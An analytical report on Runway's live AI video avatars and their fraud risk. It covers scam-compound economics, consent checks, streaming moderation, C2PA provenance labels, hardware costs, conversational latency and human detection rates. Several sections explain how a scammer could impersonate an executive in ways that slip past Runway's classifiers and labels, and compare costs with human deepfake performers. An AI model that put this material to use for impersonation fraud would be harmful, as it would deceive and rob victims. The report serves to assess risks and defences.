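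Counts of deepfakes are also a poor guide to fraud. In its version of Lyu's forecast, Fortune (2025) cites an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that the number online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025. It gives the annual growth as almost 900%, but a sixteenfold rise over two years is about 300% a year. The estimate also covers deepfakes in general, so it can't show how many people used one to steal.

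In July 2026 the Hong Kong government said that police keep no breakdown of AI use in blackmail cases, because AI is a tool and not a category of crime. That is reasonable for a police force, but nobody will be able to use the official statistics to measure the effect of a new video model.

### What a generated avatar would add

The main reply to this argument is that a generated avatar, unlike a face swap, doesn't need a person on the call. The Hung Hom ring could use a false face on a call only when a scammer was free to take it. With an avatar and a voice agent, a gang could in principle answer every target who asked for a video call, at any hour and in the target's language.

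Scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos hire people as "AI models" to appear on deepfake video calls. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) summarised a WIRED report on these recruits on 24 March 2026, the day after PetaPixel published its warning. The job advertisements described around a hundred live calls a day. Even in a twelve-hour shift, that leaves about seven minutes per call, which fits the brief verification calls that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues.

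The work does not seem to cost much per call. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* reports that "face models" had charged scam bosses as much as $6,000 a month. At that rate, someone taking a hundred calls a day for 25 days would cost $2.40 a call. This is only a rough estimate because the pay and workload figures come from different advertisements, but it suggests that replacing these performers would not greatly change the economics of a large compound that needs a few minutes of video per victim.

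An avatar would be more useful to criminals who don't have a compound. The same post describes a service that rents out real women for video calls to scammers working alone, and suggests that the women are far more convincing than AI-generated faces. That comparison was with the fakes then available. A good enough avatar could replace the woman a lone scammer now has to hire for each call. It would also let any gang hold long calls with many victims at once, which one person making a hundred short appearances a day cannot do.

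Scammers who automated their calls would no longer have a human performer keeping the story straight. The Yahoo Boy who explained away his missing beard knew the whole history of the deception and had a motive to protect it. An avatar would rely on its voice agent to track what it had told each victim and to detect when a seemingly harmless remark was a test. Unlike a human performer's mistake, which ruins one call, a flaw in an automated system could ruin many before anyone noticed.

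Criminals already have some of the other parts needed to automate a deepfake call. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes little-known companies that have built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for scam operations. A gang that had both this software and false faces would still have to connect them to run the conversation without a person.

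None of these accounts describes a gang that had done so, and none mentions a Runway product. The live deceptions that police and reporters documented in detail had a human performer. This is weak evidence about 2026, because victims seldom know what software the scammers used, and the Singapore police wrote only of "deepfake technology". The FBI's latest full year of data also ended more than two months before Runway Characters went on sale.

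## Runway's case: the uses and the safeguards

Runway promotes real-time video for film-making, games, teaching, customer support and simulation. It acknowledges that scammers could misuse the technology and relies on usage rules, automated filters and labels on its output to stop them. These safeguards are much better suited to catching nudity or famous faces than fraudulent calls.

### What real-time video is for

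Runway mainly wants to eliminate the time film-makers spend waiting. In its September article on instant generation, Runway wrote that users often describe generating and revising clips as the slowest part of their work. If a clip comes out wrong, they have to start again. With instant feedback, they could spend that time directing the scene.

Faster generation should also be cheaper, because each video uses a GPU for less time. Runway expects lower costs to make new uses affordable. It did not say how much costs would fall, but its help page lists Characters at $0.20 a minute. Cheaper video would help criminals too, since Gressel and colleagues found that cost was the main barrier to automation in scam compounds.

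In the long run, Runway expects interactive experiences to be the biggest use of AI-generated media. In May, it suggested game characters who can discuss their world with a player, and tutors who notice when a student is confused. People could also rehearse difficult conversations, such as dealing with an angry customer or, for police officers, calming a confrontation. Developers could test robots and self-driving cars in simulated surroundings that react immediately. McDowell also argued that avatars improve access because they are available at any hour and in any language, and a student can practise the same conversation a hundred times without anyone judging them.

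Most of these uses are still proposals. Runway called a responsive tutor "categorically more effective than a static lesson" but cited no study. It also wrote about teaching across grade levels, but its usage policy prohibits characters intended to engage anyone under 18, which, as written, excludes nearly all schoolchildren.

Few of these uses need a real person's face. A robot simulator needs no face, and a tutor, game character or support agent can have an invented one. Runway could therefore be strict about real people's faces without giving up much of the benefit it describes.

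### What the first customers did

The BBC put a Runway character on live television on 5 March 2026, four days before the product went on sale. According to the BBC's *AI versus experience. Can a chatbot match a gardener's expertise?* (2026), an avatar called Ava answered gardening questions from viewers of Morning Live. The gardening expert Mark Lane then tested its advice with practical demonstrations.

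Runway's *How BBC Studios Brought a Live AI Avatar to Broadcast Television* is an interview with Andy Corp, head of product at BBC Studios, the BBC's commercial arm. Corp's team had looked at interactive avatars six to eight months earlier and found them not really usable. This time they went from idea to broadcast in about a week, and the avatar was on air for just over six minutes. Runway advertises the conversation as having "no latency", but its product page gives a delay of 1.75 seconds before a character starts to respond.

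The BBC took its own precautions, none of which a scammer would take. It chose a look for Ava that was clearly not human, and the presenters told viewers that Ava was an AI. It also kept to one subject and had an expert ready to correct mistakes.

The advertising agency R/GA did use a real person's face, building an avatar of its founder, Bob Greenberg, for a party to launch a book about the company. Greenberg saw a prototype and approved of it. According to Runway, the avatar answered 145 questions across 20 conversations. Greenberg's nephew asked it to name its favourite family member. It named Greenberg's late brother Dick, the nephew's father, and spoke about how close the brothers had been. R/GA's creative director recalled that everyone teared up.

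The avatar could answer because Greenberg had talked about his brother throughout the book. This is a good advertisement for Runway Characters, but it is also a little worrying, because the avatar gave a relative a moving answer based on a book, whereas the imitation that Wellyanto and colleagues tested in typed chats drew on ten years of private messages. Everybody at the party knew they were talking to software, so the episode doesn't show that the avatar could have deceived the relative.

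### The rules

McDowell published Runway's safety statement on 12 March, three days after Characters went on sale. The statement included no test results to support its claim that, for now, "few people will genuinely believe that they are talking to a real person". McDowell wrote that Runway did not think it had solved the problems.

At launch, Runway banned avatars of children and required authorisation for avatars of public figures and of characters protected by intellectual property rights. Avatars were not allowed to give medical, legal or financial advice, or to imitate therapy. The ban on financial advice would cover a fake investment adviser, but Runway could enforce it only if it recognised the adviser as fake.

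Runway's usage policy, last updated on 6 March (Runway, 2026), bans customers from using the service to defraud, scam or deliberately mislead people. They may not impersonate a person or organisation, or misrepresent their connection to one, and they need permission to use another person's image, video or audio. An earlier version mentioned only images and video, so the company seems to have added audio around the time it launched talking characters.

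This policy bans every type of scam discussed so far. But scammers will ignore it, so its value depends on what Runway can detect.

Runway is vaguer about whether people must know they are talking to an AI. According to McDowell, the company encourages clear disclosure and "in some contexts" requires it, but the statement doesn't specify which ones.

Runway's instructions for sending a character to a Zoom, Google Meet or Teams call include a sample persona with no direction to reveal that it is an AI. The persona is Lydia Marin, a new employee at her first company-wide meeting, who has a degree from Barcelona, a previous job and a fondness for making pasta. Runway instructs the character to stay quiet until somebody speaks to it and to address people by the names on their screens. The example was probably meant as a playful demonstration, but a customer who copied it would have a character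 designed to pass as a human colleague.

### Checking consent

McDowell asked what verification Runway should require before someone makes an avatar of a real person, and left the question open. For a private person's face, the company seems to rely on the customer's word. Runway's help page on creating characters warns that an unsuitable picture, or a name or personality that breaks the usage policy, may cause an error. It doesn't describe any step where the person in the picture has to agree, though Runway may have checks that it doesn't publicise.

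Runway describes two procedures for voices. One, described in *Voice verification*, covers custom voices in Generative Audio, Runway's tool for making speech and matching lips to it. The speaker must give consent by reading a short script in Runway's web app, and the voice must match the one in the sample. Runway says it makes no exceptions to these requirements.

Runway's *Custom voices* describes the service that supplies cloned voices to live characters. A developer provides a recording of between 10 seconds and five minutes, or a link to one on the web. The instructions don't mention a consent recording. Runway may still perform a check, but if it doesn't, its rules are weaker for the product in which a stolen voice could do more harm.

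Other companies have shown that a stricter check is practical. When developers clone a voice, OpenAI asks them for a consent recording as well as a sample. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes a system in which the speaker reads a phrase the company chooses. Speechify compares the recording with the phrase and the cloned voice, then keeps it as evidence of consent. It is retiring an older system that accepted a name and an email address.

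There is less information about rival avatar makers. According to *Consent as Infrastructure*, an unsigned web page, Synthesia asks for a consent video and uses facial recognition to check that the same person appears in the footage used to make the avatar. HeyGen reportedly has a simpler version of this check. DeepBrain AI's *Can I create a Custom Avatar of a celebrity?* describes software that blocks avatars resembling public figures, and staff who review cases where an ordinary person looks like a celebrity. It doesn't describe a check for private people. If these accounts are right, Runway does less than Synthesia and HeyGen to protect a private person's face, and about as much as DeepBrain AI.

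A company can more easily ask for a consent video when its customers already have to film the person. Runway needs only one picture, and many of its customers upload mascots or invented people, who can't consent. To enforce a rule about real faces, Runway would have to distinguish a photograph of a private person from a realistic invented face, which is difficult.

Consent checks would also do little against scammers who invent their personas. The Hung Hom ring used AI-generated women, so it needed nobody's permission. The checks would help more against scammers who impersonate executives or relatives, because those scams depend on a particular person's face or voice.

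### Moderating a live stream

When Runway generates an ordinary clip, it can check the result before anyone sees it. Its classifiers, models trained to recognise banned material, first scan the user's prompt and any picture or video supplied with it. If these pass, the video model makes the clip. The classifiers then scan the clip, and Runway either blocks it or shows it to the user.

Streaming removes that second check, because the user watches each part of the video as soon as it exists. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, published on 16 September, described a replacement that Runway had designed and tested:

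1. Classifiers screen the user's input. They have to work faster than before, or the user will notice the delay.
2. If the input passes, the model starts streaming video to the user, and the system sends frames from the stream to a safety classifier.
3. If the classifier finds a problem, the system halts the stream.
4. Before the user can download or share the video, a final check looks at all of it, since a frame that seems harmless alone may be harmful in context.

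The frame check uses CoPE-B, a classifier from the company Zentropi. It adapts Google's Gemma 4, which has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion in each calculation, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model. A review takes less than half a second on average. At 24 frames per second, a user could see up to about a dozen banned frames before the stream stops, and more if a review is slower than average.

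In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the worst content. Borderline prompts were more likely to get through and sometimes produced glimpses of banned material, and McDowell gave nudity as an example. The article doesn't discuss fraud, impersonation, or any check on what a character says aloud.

McDowell also presented the system as preparation for real-time models that Runway planned to release in the following months. The article doesn't say whether Characters, which was already on sale, uses the system.

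### How the safeguards would fare against a scam call

A scammer could pose as a company's finance director, using a photograph from its website and a voice copied from a recorded talk. Filters for children and public figures would not block this, because the director is neither a child nor famous.

A check on the character's written instructions might stop the scammer if the instructions mentioned an urgent and secret transfer. It would be less likely to catch instructions that gave only a name, a job title and some background facts, because honest customers supply the same details, as does Runway's Lydia example.

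Runway may not have the instructions. According to its developer documentation, customers can connect a voice agent from another company, such as ElevenLabs. In that case, Runway animates the face to match the agent's speech and runs no conversation model of its own. The sound still passes through Runway's system, so the company could in principle listen for signs of fraud. Its usage policy mentions automated and human review of harmful inputs and outputs, but Runway has not said whether this includes live speech.

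During the call, every frame shows an adult talking, with nothing to trigger a classifier that looks for violent or indecent images. The deception lies in the caller's claimed identity and request. To recognise it, Runway would need to know whether the director had agreed to the avatar, or whether the request for money was genuine. The final check comes too late to help the victim, and the scammer doesn't need to download the video.

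In its overview of its safeguards, Runway says it aims to prevent "content that is inherently harmful" while preserving creative freedom. That is a sensible aim for a film-making tool, since a film can depict fraud without defrauding anyone. But a fraudulent call can consist entirely of content that would be harmless in another setting.

Runway could suspend the account after the call, and it invites people to report avatars that use their likeness without consent. But the real finance director would probably never see the call, and the victim would have no obvious way to know that the video came from Runway. Suspension may also be only a small setback for the scammer, because new developer accounts come with enough free credit for about 30 minutes of character video.

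The safeguards are still worth having. Filters for public figures should help against fake celebrity endorsements, which the FBI lists as a method used by investment scammers. Runway also keeps transcripts, and sometimes recordings, of conversations. Customers can retrieve these afterward, and they could help investigators. But a careful criminal might avoid Runway for that reason and use a model that no company supervises.

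### What a C2PA label can do

Runway's other safeguard is a label showing where a video came from. McDowell promised that output from the company's real-time models would carry C2PA signals. C2PA, publicly called Content Credentials, is a technical standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin to the file. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it.

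C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how software labels an AI-generated file. The software records statements, called assertions, about how the file was made. These can include the time, the program's name and a standard code meaning that a trained model created the content. Another assertion ties the label to the file, usually through a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them.

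The software then lists the assertions in a claim and signs it with a private key. The whole package, called a manifest, can be stored inside the file or elsewhere. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and see whether the contents still match what was signed.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that software reading a label like this only extracts what the creator or publisher put there and checks for tampering. It doesn't examine the picture for signs of AI, so it isn't a deepfake detector. People can also remove the label, and C2PA allows this by design because many ordinary programs strip such data from files.

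C2PA can recover a lost label through an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint calculated from the picture and kept in a registry. Either can survive simple changes, such as cropping or a screenshot, and lead back to the stored manifest.

These safeguards work best for clips that people post online. TikTok, for example, reads the C2PA data in uploaded videos and labels those that the data identifies as AI-generated. That could help with something like the fake Michael Jordan clip, if the tool that made it had attached C2PA data and nobody had removed it.

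A live stream is harder to sign because there is no finished file. C2PA's newer specifications divide the stream into segments of a few seconds. One method puts a full manifest in every segment. The other adds a small signed message to each segment, which the viewer's player checks during playback, as in a demonstration by the company Qualabs that Haller describes.

The signed messages need much less data than full manifests. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports 0.56% extra bandwidth for the messages, while earlier work on low-bandwidth streams found about 5% for full manifests. These were experiments, and in July 2026 IPTC wrote that no production system for live streams existed yet.

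Even a working version would probably not label a character on a video call. SVTA, a streaming industry group, offers software for checking both methods, but the software is for live streams made of MP4 segments. Runway's live sessions use WebRTC, a technology for calls in web browsers that sends video continuously rather than in such segments.

When a character joins a meeting, a bot feeds the character's picture and sound into the call. LemonSlice's *Zoom meetings* describes a similar arrangement for a rival avatar. A C2PA label would be useful only if Zoom or Teams carried it to the other participants, checked it and displayed it. Runway's meeting instructions don't mention such a label, and they describe the character as appearing "as a regular participant". So the C2PA data very probably doesn't reach the person it is supposed to warn.

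An invisible watermark has a better chance of surviving because it is part of the picture. Runway said in an older statement, *Foundations for Safe Generative Media*, that it added one to every generation. It is unclear whether this applies to live characters, or whether the mark would survive video-call compression. The meeting app would also have to check for it during the call. Otherwise, the watermark could help only if the victim had recorded the call and someone tested the recording, and by then the money might be gone.

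## How close live avatars are to ordinary hardware and natural conversation

In March, New Atlas wrote that live AI video was "not in the hands of the spammers and scammers yet", because Runway's demonstration had run on an Nvidia supercomputer. Its writer expected this obstacle to disappear, since hardware limits seldom last.

People could already use talking avatars without special hardware when the article appeared. Runway Characters had gone on sale about ten days earlier, and customers needed only a web browser because Runway supplied the GPUs. Hardware still affects what a conversation costs and whether criminals can run an avatar on their own machines, where no company can suspend their account.

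### How a clip model becomes a live one

Most AI video comes from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in a series of passes until a picture appears. An ordinary clip model does this to the whole clip at once. It can use both earlier and later frames to shape each frame, which helps keep the clip consistent, but viewers can't watch any of it until every frame is ready.

In September, Runway explained how it retrains such a model to stream. It first trains the model to generate frames one at a time, using only the frames that came before. The user supplies an opening frame and a caption, and the model continues from there. At this stage of training, the earlier frames come from real video, so they contain none of the model's own errors.

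The result is still too slow, because every frame takes many passes. Runway speeds it up by distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher" model that sees the whole clip at once. Another model tracks what the student's output currently looks like, and training moves that output closer to the teacher's until the student can finish a frame in a few passes (four in Runway Characters).

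A student model trained only to continue real footage soon produces worse video when it has to continue its own, because it builds new frames on the small mistakes in earlier ones. A language model can correct itself in the next sentence, but Runway says a small flaw in one video frame can grow into a large distortion.

Runway addresses this by training the student on its own output. The student generates each frame using its earlier frames as context, mistakes included, and learns to bring the video back towards what the teacher would have produced. Runway found that most of the improvement came from this training. It starts with short sequences and lengthens them, because early in training a long sequence drifts so far that the teacher's corrections no longer fit it.

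*Vidu S1* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another live character model, released in July by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Shengshu Technology. The researchers also began with a model that processes whole clips, made it generate video in order, and distilled it, in their case to three passes. To prepare it for flaws in its own earlier frames, they sometimes added noise to the earlier frames used in training. Distillation alone often made the camera drift and the picture degrade, so they added a second training objective to keep the output stable.

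Both teams drew on published research, including the distillation method. A criminal gang would struggle to train a model like this from scratch, but other developers don't need Runway's secrets to build one, and some of those developers release their models to the public.

### Does the face still drift?

The drift that PetaPixel reported in March is caused by errors that accumulate. If each frame looks slightly less like the original photograph than the one before, the person on the screen gradually starts to look like someone else.

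Developers now limit this drift with a fixed reference as well as with training. In Runway Characters, the model generates each new frame using the last six compressed frames and a block of data that it writes once, at the start of the session, presumably from the uploaded picture and the instructions. Agarwal and colleagues explain that each compressed frame expands into four frames of video, so the six cover exactly one second. The model can't use frames from a minute ago, but it can always use the original block of data.

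Vidu S1, by Zhang and colleagues, has a similar anchor, made from the user's picture and the first generated frame. It also keeps two versions of each recent frame. The model works from the noisy version during the early passes and the clean one during the last. The noisy version preserves the general movement but hides fine detail, so the model is less likely to copy small defects from one frame to the next.

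Zhang and colleagues say that Vidu S1 can run indefinitely without drifting. On a standard set of talking-head videos, it scored 0.9192 for keeping the person's identity, practically the same as the commercial service HeyGen (0.9191) and well above the open model Live Avatar (0.8127). These good results are averages over test videos, and the team did not publish scores showing how closely a face still matched its photograph after half an hour.

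Runway's long tests don't settle this question either. Agarwal and colleagues ran ten-minute sessions to check whether their shortcuts for speed worsened lip sync. They found no sign of it, but they ran only four sessions for each version of the software and measured lip movements rather than likeness.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LPM 1.0* that existing models struggle to be expressive, fast and stable at once. Models built for speed and stability tend to move stiffly and repetitively, while more expressive ones are usually too slow for live use. They also point out that a single photograph does not show a person's teeth, profile or the wrinkles that appear when they smile, so the model has to invent these and may invent them differently later on.

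Their own model uses several pictures of the character, and its live version seems to lose little quality. When people compared the live version with the slower original at the same resolution, they judged the two indistinguishable in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the scene and what they were rating.

Drift is a bigger problem for a television presenter than for a scammer. The job advertisements for deepfake performers implied calls of about seven minutes, and the fake executives in the Arup fraud made an excuse to leave. A face that stays consistent for ten minutes would be good enough for many scams, and a scammer whose avatar began to change could hang up and blame the connection.

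### The frame budget

Live video is difficult to generate because the model must keep up with playback. Runway Characters plays at 24 frames per second and produces frames in groups of four, so the model must finish a new group every 166.7 milliseconds for as long as the call lasts. The player holds only a few groups in reserve, and if the model falls further behind than that, the picture freezes and the voice stops. This would look much like a bad connection to the person on the other end.

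Agarwal and colleagues calculate that each frame takes 93.3 trillion arithmetic operations. At 24 frames per second:

93.3 trillion × 24 = 2.24 quadrillion operations per second

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that many AI companies use, can perform at most 1.98 quadrillion operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic involved. So even at peak speed, one H100 would be too slow for one conversation.

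Runway spreads the model over three H100s and uses a fourth to turn the compressed frames into pictures and process the speech. The three have a combined peak of 5.94 quadrillion operations per second, and the video needs less than 40% of that. The rest is lost while the chips exchange results, convert numbers between formats and do other supporting work. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that two chips would take about 230 milliseconds for each group of frames, far over the limit.

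Runway has quickly reduced the hardware it uses for each conversation. At launch in March, each conversation ran on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Runway then moved to four B200s, which are newer and faster, and by mid-August it was using four H100s.

Better software made the last step possible. On four H100s, the launch version took 241 milliseconds to generate each group of frames and ran at only 16.4 frames per second. The model stores calculations about the earlier frames it can use, and it reads that store 240 times for each group. The launch version wasted much of its time reprocessing the whole store at every read, although only about an eighth of the contents were new. Agarwal and colleagues changed the software to do most of this work once, when it adds a new frame. This change and some smaller improvements cut the time to 159 milliseconds and let the system sustain 24.5 frames per second.

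That leaves a margin of 2%, but it has been enough in practice. Over seven weeks of ordinary use, 99.5% of sessions lasting at least a second averaged more than 23.5 frames per second. A further change, which Runway redeployed in October after an earlier failure, reduced the time to 147 milliseconds.

Newer chips will probably reduce the number needed again. In Runway's tests, three B200s could run the model at its normal precision. Two could run it at lower precision, but the images then differed more from the normal output than two ordinary runs differ from each other. Runway treats the two-chip result as a limit on speed rather than a usable setting.

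### What an hour of conversation costs

Companies can rent H100s by the hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, an index of actual transactions at specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 per chip per hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Four chips therefore cost $10.96 an hour, or about 18 cents a minute, at the transaction price, and $14.12 an hour at the advertised rate.

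IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists hourly rates per chip from $1.49 at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. At four chips per conversation, an hour would cost about $6 to $28. Amazon charges $5.97 per chip for prepaid capacity, but rents out eight chips together, enough for two conversations.

Runway's price for Characters, 20 cents a minute or $12 an hour, is only slightly above the transaction rate for the chips. Runway probably pays less than that rate, since its price also has to cover the voice agent and idle machines. Idle time is hard to avoid because a machine takes a median of six and a half minutes to get ready, so the company has to keep spare ones running for customers who want to start a call immediately. A gang renting its own chips would have the same problem.

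The computing for a conversation costs roughly half what it did in March because Runway needs half as many chips, and each chip costs about as much as before. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the average rent for an H100 dropped from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely moved, and was $2.80 in March 2026. At the March price, the eight chips Runway needed then come to $22.40 an hour.

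At 18 cents a minute, a seven-minute verification call costs about $1.28 in computing, compared with the rough estimate of $2.40 for a human performer in a scam compound. The saving is small, and it shrinks once the gang pays for a voice agent and idle machines. At Amazon's rate, the computing alone would cost more than the performer.

The hardware required also makes it hard for one small group to talk to thousands of people at once. A company running a chatbot can process many users' requests together on the same chip, which makes each request cheap. Runway can't do this with Characters, because a single conversation already keeps its chips busy. A thousand simultaneous calls would need 4,000 H100s, which cost about $11,000 an hour to rent. A gang could pay for that if enough of the calls made money, but it would find it much harder to rent so many chips without attracting attention.

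### Smaller machines and models anyone can download

Other developers have made live avatars run on cheaper hardware by accepting a smaller picture or a smaller model. Zhang and colleagues report that Vidu S1 averages 42 frames per second on RTX 5090s, Nvidia graphics cards sold for gaming. Its picture is 960 by 540 pixels, about two-thirds as many pixels as Runway's, but large enough for a face in a video-call window.

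Users of Vidu S1 can upload a photograph of a real person, choose a voice, and tell the character aloud what to do while the video runs. Shengshu, its developer, compared it with two commercial rivals, HeyGen and LemonSlice, using test material Shengshu had designed. The raters always preferred Vidu S1 for following instructions about movement.

Zhang and colleagues split Vidu S1's work between several graphics cards, so their results do not prove that one gaming computer is enough. They don't say how many cards they used, so nobody can calculate the cost of a conversation from their figures. They also don't report the delay between turns in a conversation. The public can try the model in an online demo, but Shengshu has not offered it for download, so the company can still control who uses it.

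Runway's model is also closed. Two live video systems that Agarwal and colleagues tested are public, with both the code and the trained models available to anyone. Each has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, against about 57 billion in Runway's. Runway ran them on the same four H100s as its own:

| System | Picture size | Frames per second | Delay | Fast enough for live video? |
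|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Characters | 704 × 1088 | 24.8 | 0.29 s | Yes |
| StreamDiffusionV2 | 480 × 832 | 20.6 | 3.20 s | No |
| StreamDiffusionV2, smaller picture | 512 × 512 | 30.2 | 2.18 s | Yes |
| StreamDiffusionV2, one pass | 512 × 512 | 57.2 | 0.34 s | Yes |
| Live Avatar, as released | 384 × 704 | 21.3 | 1.43 s | No |
| Live Avatar, three passes | 384 × 704 | 42.3 | 1.13 s | Yes |
| Live Avatar, Runway's picture size | 704 × 1088 | 6.3 | Not given | No |

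The delay is the time between input reaching the system and the matching frames coming out. Much of the difference in delay comes from how each system divides the work among its GPUs. The two open systems arrange their GPUs like an assembly line, which keeps every GPU busy but means each piece of video has to go through them one after another. Runway's three GPUs work on the same piece together. The open models also need more calculation per frame at high resolution, despite having fewer parameters. At Runway's picture size, Live Avatar takes 166 trillion operations per frame, compared with 93 trillion for Characters.

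Runway had an interest in the outcome, and the comparison is a little unfair to its rivals. Live Avatar is designed for five GPUs, but Runway tested it on four because Characters uses four. StreamDiffusionV2 responded nearly as quickly as Runway's model when limited to one pass per frame. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare picture quality, so it is unclear how much the single pass reduces it.

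Neither open system is ready for a scam call as it stands. StreamDiffusionV2 transforms incoming video, so somebody still has to be on camera, as with a face swap. Live Avatar does generate an avatar, but the released version processes the whole audio file before it starts, so it can't respond to a live conversation. A competent programmer could probably change that. The modified version would need about five H100s, at $13.70 an hour, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that each piece of speech would reach the viewer about a second and a half after it arrived.

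Much smaller systems also exist. Agarwal and colleagues list VASA-1, a 2024 research model that generated talking faces at 40 frames per second on a single RTX 4090, an earlier gaming card. They also list AVTR-1, from September 2026, which its makers call an open stack for interactive avatars. It has 153 million parameters, while Runway's model has more than 300 times as many. AVTR-1 runs at 25 frames per second on one GPU and starts animating speech less than half a second after receiving it.

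By the time New Atlas published its article, generating a talking face live had not required a supercomputer for about two years. Runway says it chose a large model to get a more detailed and consistent picture of almost any character. These measurements don't show how much of that quality a scammer needs. The face swaps that 404 Media tested ran on a gaming laptop, and they are still the cheaper choice for a gang that has people to put on camera.

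### Why a fast first frame does not make a natural conversation

The figure of under 100 milliseconds in Runway's demonstration is shorter than the roughly 200 milliseconds people usually take to answer each other, but that doesn't necessarily mean an avatar can now reply as quickly as a person.

But Runway started the clock when the model received a prompt. On a call, the video model has nothing to work from until the voice agent has decided that the other person has finished, worked out an answer and begun to speak it. Runway measured each part of this delay in Characters:

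| Part of the delay | Median |
|---|---|
| Voice agent, from the end of the user's speech to the start of its own | 1.42 s |
| Runway's video pipeline | 0.49 s |
| Delivery to the user | about 0.19 s |
| Whole turn | 2.13 s |

The parts do not add up exactly because each is a separate median. If Runway cut the video pipeline to 0.1 seconds, the turn would still take about 1.7 seconds. Even if the video model took no time, the pause would be more than 1.5 seconds.

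Runway's October improvement lets the model finish each group of frames sooner. This gives Runway spare capacity, but users don't hear the answer any earlier because the model then has to wait for the next piece of speech. In May, Runway wrote that a quicker voice agent was the best way to reduce the delay.

The measurements come from a small test in which Runway's staff timed 43 complete turns in their own sessions, using synthetic speech for the user. The pause was 1.45 seconds or less in the fastest tenth of turns and 3 seconds or more in the slowest tenth. The median agrees well with the company's May figures of 1.75 seconds on its servers plus about 0.4 seconds for the connection.

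A two-second pause is ten times the human average, but the comparison makes avatars look a little worse than they are, because Runway's figure includes internet delay, which also affects ordinary video calls. A person may also take two seconds to answer an awkward question, though it would be unusual for them to pause that long before every answer, including "yes" and "hello".

Interruptions are awkward too, because some of the character's speech is already on its way through the system when a user starts talking over it. In 11 such cases, the last of that speech left Runway's servers a median of 0.78 seconds after the voice agent registered the interruption. So the character keeps talking for most of a second after a person would probably have stopped.

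Characters in Runway's live sessions spend between 52% and 61% of their time listening. Zeng and colleagues argue that most avatar models neglect listening because they learn only to match a face to its own speech. Listeners nod, look away, start to smile or show that they are about to speak, and LPM 1.0 uses the user's voice to generate these reactions as it listens. According to Runway, the character's own speech shapes each frame in Characters, so a nod while the user is talking is probably not a response to what the user said. This doesn't show whether people on a call would notice.

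The long pause is unlikely to last. The voice agent's 1.42 seconds is typical of a commercial product, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a test in which Moshi, a model that takes in speech and produces speech directly, began to answer after 0.27 seconds. With an agent that fast, a turn in Characters would take about one second. Wan-Streamer, which handles the conversation and the video in one model, responds in about 0.55 seconds according to its developers, including an assumed 0.35 seconds for the network. Its picture is only 640 by 368 pixels, and developers measure such delays in different ways, so these figures indicate what is possible but can't be used to rank the systems.

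A live avatar's answers have to be good as well as fast. The language models that did well in the experiments on persuasion by text did not have to produce speech or animate a face at the same time. Nobody has yet shown that the fastest voice models are as persuasive.

### When a person does the talking

A scammer can avoid most of the delay by answering the victim through a microphone while the video model animates a face to match. This would eliminate the voice agent's 1.42 seconds. The pause would then depend on how quickly the scammer replied and the avatar repeated the words.

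One of Runway's tests comes close to this arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues sent 30 recorded answers to Characters through its public interface, with no voice agent composing them, and timed how long the avatar's voice took to reach a viewer. The median was 0.56 seconds, of which about 0.11 seconds came from the test equipment and connection. If the scammer began answering after the normal human delay of 0.2 seconds, the victim would wait about 0.8 seconds, or roughly one second including the time the victim's own words take to reach the scammer.

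A real call would probably be somewhat slower than that, because the test sent recorded speech as fast as the system would accept it, whereas a person's words arrive only as they speak them. A scammer who also wanted to change their voice would need more software, which would add more delay. Even so, the pause would be about half as long as in a fully automated conversation, and much easier to blame on a poor connection.

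This would give up the main advantage of a generated avatar, because each call would again occupy a person. But that person would not have to perform on camera, so a gang could use any worker who was good at talking, in any room, instead of hiring "AI models" for face-swapped calls. The worker would have less control over the avatar's expressions. A scammer using a face swap can smile at a joke, but one using a face driven only by speech may have to laugh aloud before the avatar reacts.

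## Whether live fakes are harder to detect than pre-rendered ones

A live fake should usually look worse than a pre-rendered one. Someone making a clip can generate it many times, keep the best version and fix flaws such as a badly drawn hand. A live model gets one attempt at each frame and has milliseconds to finish it. The target can also ask a live caller to stand up or turn around, which isn't possible with a clip.

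But a person on a call has less chance to notice the flaws. People can replay a suspicious clip, look for its source or show it to a friend. They can't do this with a call unless someone records it, and the target has to judge the picture while following a conversation, perhaps about a relative who urgently needs money.

In the version of the forecast published by Fortune, Lyu predicts that real-time fakes will evade detection systems more easily because they will closely copy the nuances of a person's appearance. This is a prediction about the quality of future models, and that quality is harder to reach in live video because the model has so little time to generate it.

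A live fake can answer questions, so it is harder to expose than a recording like the one probably used against Arup, at least when someone on the call thinks to ask it something.

### Runway's test of five-second clips

In January 2026 Runway published *The Turing Reel*, a study of whether people could tell real video from the output of Gen-4.5. Each of 1,043 people watched 20 five-second clips, half real and half generated, and could look at each for up to ten seconds. They answered correctly 57.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did about equally well on real clips (58.0%) and generated ones (56.1%).

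Runway emphasised that fewer than 10% of participants could tell the difference. That figure counts only the 99 people (9.5%) who got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. If everyone had guessed, about 22 would have reached that score. The test was too short to identify people with moderate skill, because someone who could judge such clips correctly 65% of the time would score 15 or more in only about a quarter of attempts. The average score of 57.1% is a better guide to how well people did.

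Participants correctly judged clips of faces, hands and human actions 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 45% to 47% for clips of animals and architecture. The higher range is more relevant to a video call, which mostly shows a face.

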